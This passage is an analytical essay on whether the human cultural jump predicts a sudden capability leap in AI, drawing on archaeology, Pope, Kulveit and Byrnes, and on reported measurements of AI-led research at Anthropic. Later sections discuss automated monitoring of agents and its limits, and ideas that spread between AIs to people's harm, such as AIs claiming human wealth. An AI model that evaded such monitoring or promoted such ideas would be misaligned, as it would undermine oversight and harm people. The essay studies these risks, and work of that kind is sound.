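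Later work suggests the same. *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers* reports a simulation in which simple forms of social learning were enough to give groups different traditions, but knowledge accumulated only when tasks were very difficult and foragers could learn by observation. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a tournament between learning strategies, in which those that tried to refine existing behaviour generally did poorly where little refinement had yet taken place. Denton and colleagues (2023) suggest that several barriers together keep cumulative culture rare, according to the summary of their study in the introduction to the theme issue on evolutionary transitions.

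This gives Pope an answer to Kulveit's surprise, but it weakens his claim that nothing else needs explaining, because something must have carried one lineage past the barriers. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that the cause was hunter-gatherer social structure, in which people live in camps with many non-relatives and often move between them. On their account, accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to that structure. Better transmission would then be a consequence of the change that mattered, which is the causal order Kulveit suggested.

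Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, doubt that either accumulation or accurate transmission is special to humans. They compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and the effects parents have on their young. Humpback whale songs become more complex over time and spread between groups (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). In SciTechDaily, Morgan explains that these other systems accumulate for a while until constraints stop them, while human culture keeps going. Morgan and Feldman attribute the difference to scope. Animal cultures affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures extend to clothing, table manners, storytelling and a growing list of others (The Conversation, *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*).

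The flat line in Pope's graph fits this comparison well, but his explanation of it fits less well, since a species might copy accurately and still be able to vary only a narrow range of things. Open-endedness seems closer to Kulveit's new software, although Morgan and Feldman present its cognitive basis as a hypothesis. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still debate what mental abilities cumulative culture requires and whether it is unique to humans.

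### When accumulation began

Stone tools provide evidence that avoids Kulveit's objection that living people cannot show how culture started. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools from different periods. They also estimated what toolmakers could achieve without accumulated knowledge, using the tools of other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people and randomized flaking. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took 1 to 6 steps to make, which is within the range estimated for toolmakers without accumulated knowledge. Tools then took 4 to 7 steps until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 after that.

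The increase began about twice as long ago as the first *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals. Tools with handles and the regular use of fire also appear in the Middle Pleistocene, the geological period that includes the increase. This fits badly with a commenter's claim, in reply to Kulveit, that the capacity to pass on ever more knowledge dates from around the start of our species. The commenter's evidence was that Neanderthal tools stayed the same for half a million years, but the retention model shows that a culture can stop changing without having reached the limit of what it could transmit.

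Some archaeologists would put the date earlier. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes the argument that the oldest widespread stone tools, from about 2.6 million years ago, required accumulated know-how. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of such know-how between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people made tools that modern volunteers find difficult or impossible to learn to make just by watching.

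Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, examined 103 practices from the Palaeolithic, the period before farming, and judged what kind of teaching or copying each would have needed to survive. They conclude that by 600,000 years ago people could explain things to one another deliberately, perhaps with gestures and some speech, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. New practices and more elaborate ways of passing them on developed together.

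If those dates are right, fully modern language cannot have started cultural accumulation. A simpler form of language might have, and modern language could have sped up the process later. The dates are rough, because archaeologists have to judge how hard an unfamiliar craft was to learn, and mobile foragers may leave few lasting traces of their symbolic life.

Two commenters pointed to farming as a sharp change that came much later. One, writing under Kulveit's essay, argued that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over its relatives, and that farming, which arose independently in six places from about 12,000 years ago, is a better candidate. The other, replying to Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), counted farming as a second jump and asked why there should be one. This is awkward for Pope, who describes the human jump as a one-time gain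 from keeping knowledge that had previously been lost. He could answer that larger populations and, later, writing kept adding to that gain, but then it took hundreds of thousands of years. Six independent origins are also awkward for Kulveit's spell, since chance is unlikely to produce the same improbable string six times. They suggest that conditions had become suitable for farming in many places.

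The research supports Pope's description of animal traditions levelling off while human culture does not, and it offers a reason why a large gain could go unused. It also shows that gradual improvements in transmission could have been enough for culture to take off. It does not support his claims that animal channels are saturated or that the ability to pass on significant knowledge is a complete explanation.

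Kulveit has good reason to say that the cause remains unknown, since current researchers defend accurate copying, social structure and open-endedness as rival explanations. The evidence that transmission and things worth transmitting grew together also fits his view. But nobody has found the high-capacity channel he attributes to monkeys, and Nim's record weakens his claim about apes and language. The maximum number of steps in making a tool also rose from 7 to 18 over some 600,000 years, which gives no sign of a single lucky discovery.

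## What uncertainty about culture implies for AI

### How much the human jump can prove

Pope explained his reasoning most clearly in a reply to Mowshowitz's 2023 response. Soares treats the human jump as evidence for general causes, meaning features of optimization that would produce sudden jumps in AI as well as in apes. The jump is evidence for such causes only if it would have been less likely without them. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because culture began to preserve the results of learning that had previously been lost. On his view, the jump therefore does not favour Soares's explanation.

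A small calculation shows how much depends on "nearly certain". It is only an illustration, and neither author proposed it. Suppose that general causes, if they exist, guarantee a jump. If they do not, some cause specific to evolution produces one with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. The jump is then 1/q times as probable with general causes as without them, a number known as the likelihood ratio. Someone who began by giving general causes a 20% chance should now give them

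0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × q).

| q | Probability of general causes after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 56% |

Pope's position is the top row of the table. Kulveit argues that nobody knows what culture did, but this doesn't necessarily move us down the table, because a person can be ignorant of the details and still have q = 1. For example, someone might not know whether fire, life in camps with non-relatives or better copying by children started the human jump, but be sure that one of them was enough and that none has a counterpart in AI. Doubt about culture lowers q only if one of the candidates could also operate among AI systems, and showing that Pope has failed to rule out a jump is not evidence for one.

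Mowshowitz argued that if civilization had developed through millions of years of steady gains, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to think differently about AI. The history we actually got must therefore count as evidence too. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible and would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities. Both can be right in the illustration. With q at 0.99, a history without a jump would rule out general causes, but it would also be very unlikely, and the observed jump raises the 20% only to 20.2%.

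Mowshowitz later accepted that an outcome that was bound to happen would be no evidence, but added that most people didn't find the mechanism obvious until they had seen the result. That is a good reason to be wary of a high q, since explaining an event afterward easily makes it look inevitable.

Pope also argues that even if AI progress and human evolution share causes, this wouldn't make the comparison valid. More steps of a more powerful optimizer produce more progress in both. He argues that for AI this predicts only that existing scaling trends will continue, while for humans it predicts an abrupt jump, because culture suddenly increased the amount of effective optimization about a billionfold. This argument relies on his account of what culture did, so Kulveit's objection applies to it too.

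### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes's objection to Pope rests on one candidate mechanism that could operate in AI. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025), he listed three ingredients of progress: generating and passing on ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating those without limit.

Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved the longer it trained, but it could use the rules of chess to determine with certainty who had won. The mathematicians rely on a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what else they know. Byrnes calls this discernment, and he thinks people can also apply it to law or military strategy, where there are no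 such rules for determining who has won.

This fills a gap in Kulveit's account, in which a practice could spread widely without leading to anything further. However, Byrnes did not build on that account. He mentions Kulveit's essay only in a footnote, where he says he got nothing out of it and it confused him.

Byrnes also shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training. He instead imagines a designer, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone and returns today. Their brains are basically the same, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without better lessons from any outsider. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI becomes able to learn in this open-ended way. He distinguishes this from AI systems designing better AI systems, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants, something our ancestors never did.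 He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes a form of selection in which a model produces many outputs, a classifier scores them, and developers train a new model on the best. They can repeat this cycle as long as a higher score means a better output. The cycle can go very far in chess and formal proofs, but he argues that in most fields the scores eventually drift away from real quality and the gains stop. Byrnes replies that human discernment improves with practice even without outside confirmation. The two disagree about whether a learner can keep improving its own judgement where no reliable check exists. This question matters more for AI than whether macaques can imitate, but neither of them has measured it.

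Results are easiest to check in mathematics. When Byrnes wrote, AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. AI systems have since done so, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. These results are new knowledge, well beyond anything in the training data. But a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can do much of the selecting in mathematics, and no such program exists for economics or military strategy. Solving many separate problems also differs from building a theory in which each result makes the next one possible. The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that AI can generate new knowledge, but weaker evidence of the open-ended accumulation Byrnes has in mind.

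### What a model keeps from a conversation

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* ends with a brief discussion of AI, in which Kulveit disputes Pope's claim that AI has no large overhang. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, or getting it to work something out, then opening a new chat window and checking whether the model has retained it. A person would have, and Kulveit thinks the contrast makes it obvious that AI systems learn far less efficiently than they could.

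The example resembles Pope's description of animals, whose learning is lost when they die. Pope looked for such losses between one model and the next, whereas Kulveit found one between conversations. The size of this loss is hard to estimate. Millions of people may explain things to a chatbot every day, but if most of what they explain is already in its training data or concerns only their own affairs, keeping it all would add little to what the model can do.

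Developers have since given many AI products a memory, which saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, when a later conversation begins. Such a system can pass Kulveit's test. But its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so the lesson lasts only while the notes survive and the system retrieves them. Notes about one user's project normally don't help anyone else. Byrnes had this limit in mind when he wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, do not select in a way that accumulates. By contrast, a person who discovers a mistake stops believing it, and a scientific community removes it from the next textbook.

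Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, would come closer to that. A lesson from one conversation could then affect every later one. The model would also need to be selective about what it learns, because a model that permanently retained everything it was told would accumulate errors as readily as discoveries.

In the discussion under his essay, Kulveit mentions another possible source of a jump, the fact that AI systems communicate in human language. When one model has learned something it cannot simply state, developers can have it write a huge number of examples and train a second model on them. The second model must then rebuild the knowledge from the text. Kulveit points to a hundred-page report by the technologist Eric Drexler, which assumes that a format better suited to the models' architecture would be far more efficient. A new code appearing among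 AI systems, as symbolic language did among people, is the type of candidate that would lower q. It would also arise between learners, unlike the cause Soares proposes. Kulveit does not estimate how large the gain would be.

### AI systems that do AI research

Pope's 2023 essay, which opens under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, describes two ways AI might still advance very quickly. AI systems could contribute to AI research and so help produce better AI researchers, with progress accelerating sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. They could also gather their own training data. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering, for instance, might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists can.

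He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor. Mowshowitz doubted this. He argued that once AI can do a human researcher's work, developers can run many fast copies in parallel, and he saw no reason why that wouldn't speed up development by orders of magnitude.

There are now some measurements of the first route. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method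 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. "Led" means that the AI did most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervised, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

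The estimate depends on Claude's ratings of Claude, and it describes how the work gets done but not how much faster it goes. A team could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still spend most of its time waiting for a training run to finish.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence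 had several plausible interpretations.

So Pope's first route is under way, and so far it resembles his description more than the human jump. A doubling is much smaller than the 100,000-fold advantage he calculated for culture over genes. But a feedback loop can start slowly and then speed up, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that extreme versions of such a loop may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

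AI models have improved on two of Byrnes's three ingredients. The first ingredient includes taking in what others have found, which a model must do to reproduce a published result. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports on a benchmark that gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. Another Anthropic experiment tested selection on a small scale, by asking whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Lasting accumulation, however, still takes place in the company as a whole, where people and AI agents together keep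 the code, write up the results and train the next model on what they have learned.

None of this would by itself show whether alignment will hold, and a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail. Pope expects alignment to survive both of his routes. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as more efficient ways to train, and expects no catastrophic interference between any of the 88 pairs. Mowshowitz objects that this is only slight evidence, because those who predict a sharp left turn think the techniques will fail at a level of capability that no model had yet reached.

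Pope had also assumed that only a reckless developer would let a powerful inner learner run unsupervised. Anthropic supervises its agents, mostly automatically. According to IT之家, one monitoring system checks actions before the agents take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. How much protection this gives depends largely on whether the systems detect the behavior that matters.

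### Culture carried by AI systems

Kulveit has since worked on a danger that does not require a jump. He and several colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence step by step as economies, states and culture come to depend on them less. He developed the argument about culture in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (February 2026).

In 1856 a young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied to the Xhosa, a people in what is now South Africa, that if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better herds and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Hardly anyone holds the belief today, because it ruined the community that held it. Kulveit thinks this dependence on human hosts has always limited how harmful a culture can be to them, much as a virus that kills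 its hosts too quickly spreads badly. But the limit does not protect a species that the virus infects only occasionally, since the virus can survive without it. If ideas come to spread mainly between AIs, they could likewise persist however much they harmed people.

He gives one small example of an idea passing through machines. In May 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AI systems soon cited to support using an eighth of a cup of glue. People would not have settled on that recipe by themselves. But a human writer was still part of the loop, and the mistake was harmless and easy to spot.

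One reader objected that Kulveit's reasoning would predict a global culture hostile to the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas can spread without Xhosa brains, yet there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Another asked why ideas that do not depend on us should be hostile to us rather than indifferent. These are good objections to the disease comparison, which explains only why a protection might disappear. But Kulveit also argues that people will still own resources, so an idea gains an advantage if it persuades them to spend those resources on spreading it through AI. One example he gives in the comments is the belief that AIs are our rightful successors and should receive our wealth.

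Tom Davidson, who has written about the 2025 paper, thinks that people can resist such ideas as consumers. He expects them to have great wealth and strong instincts against dying, and to prefer AI systems that are good for them. This would put indirect pressure even on the culture that AIs share among themselves. Kulveit replies that culture helps shape what people want, and that rich people can still adopt strange beliefs. His reply shows that wealth doesn't reliably protect people from such ideas, but it doesn't show that ideas which ruin their holders would win over most people, and the Xhosa case is memorable partly because such disasters are rare.

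Researchers have begun to study culture among AI agents directly. Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had agents decide how much to give to one another in a game where the recipient gained more than the donor gave up. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name for something. Populations settled on a shared name without central direction, and a small committed minority could sometimes switch them to another.

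These experiments show that AI agents can pass on practices and that a group can develop habits its designers did not write into any one agent. But the researchers chose the games and the rewards, and in the first study they decided which agents survived. This is very different from a search that finds its own equivalents of fire or trade. The agents' weights also stayed fixed, so whatever a group learned lasted only as long as the text that contained it.
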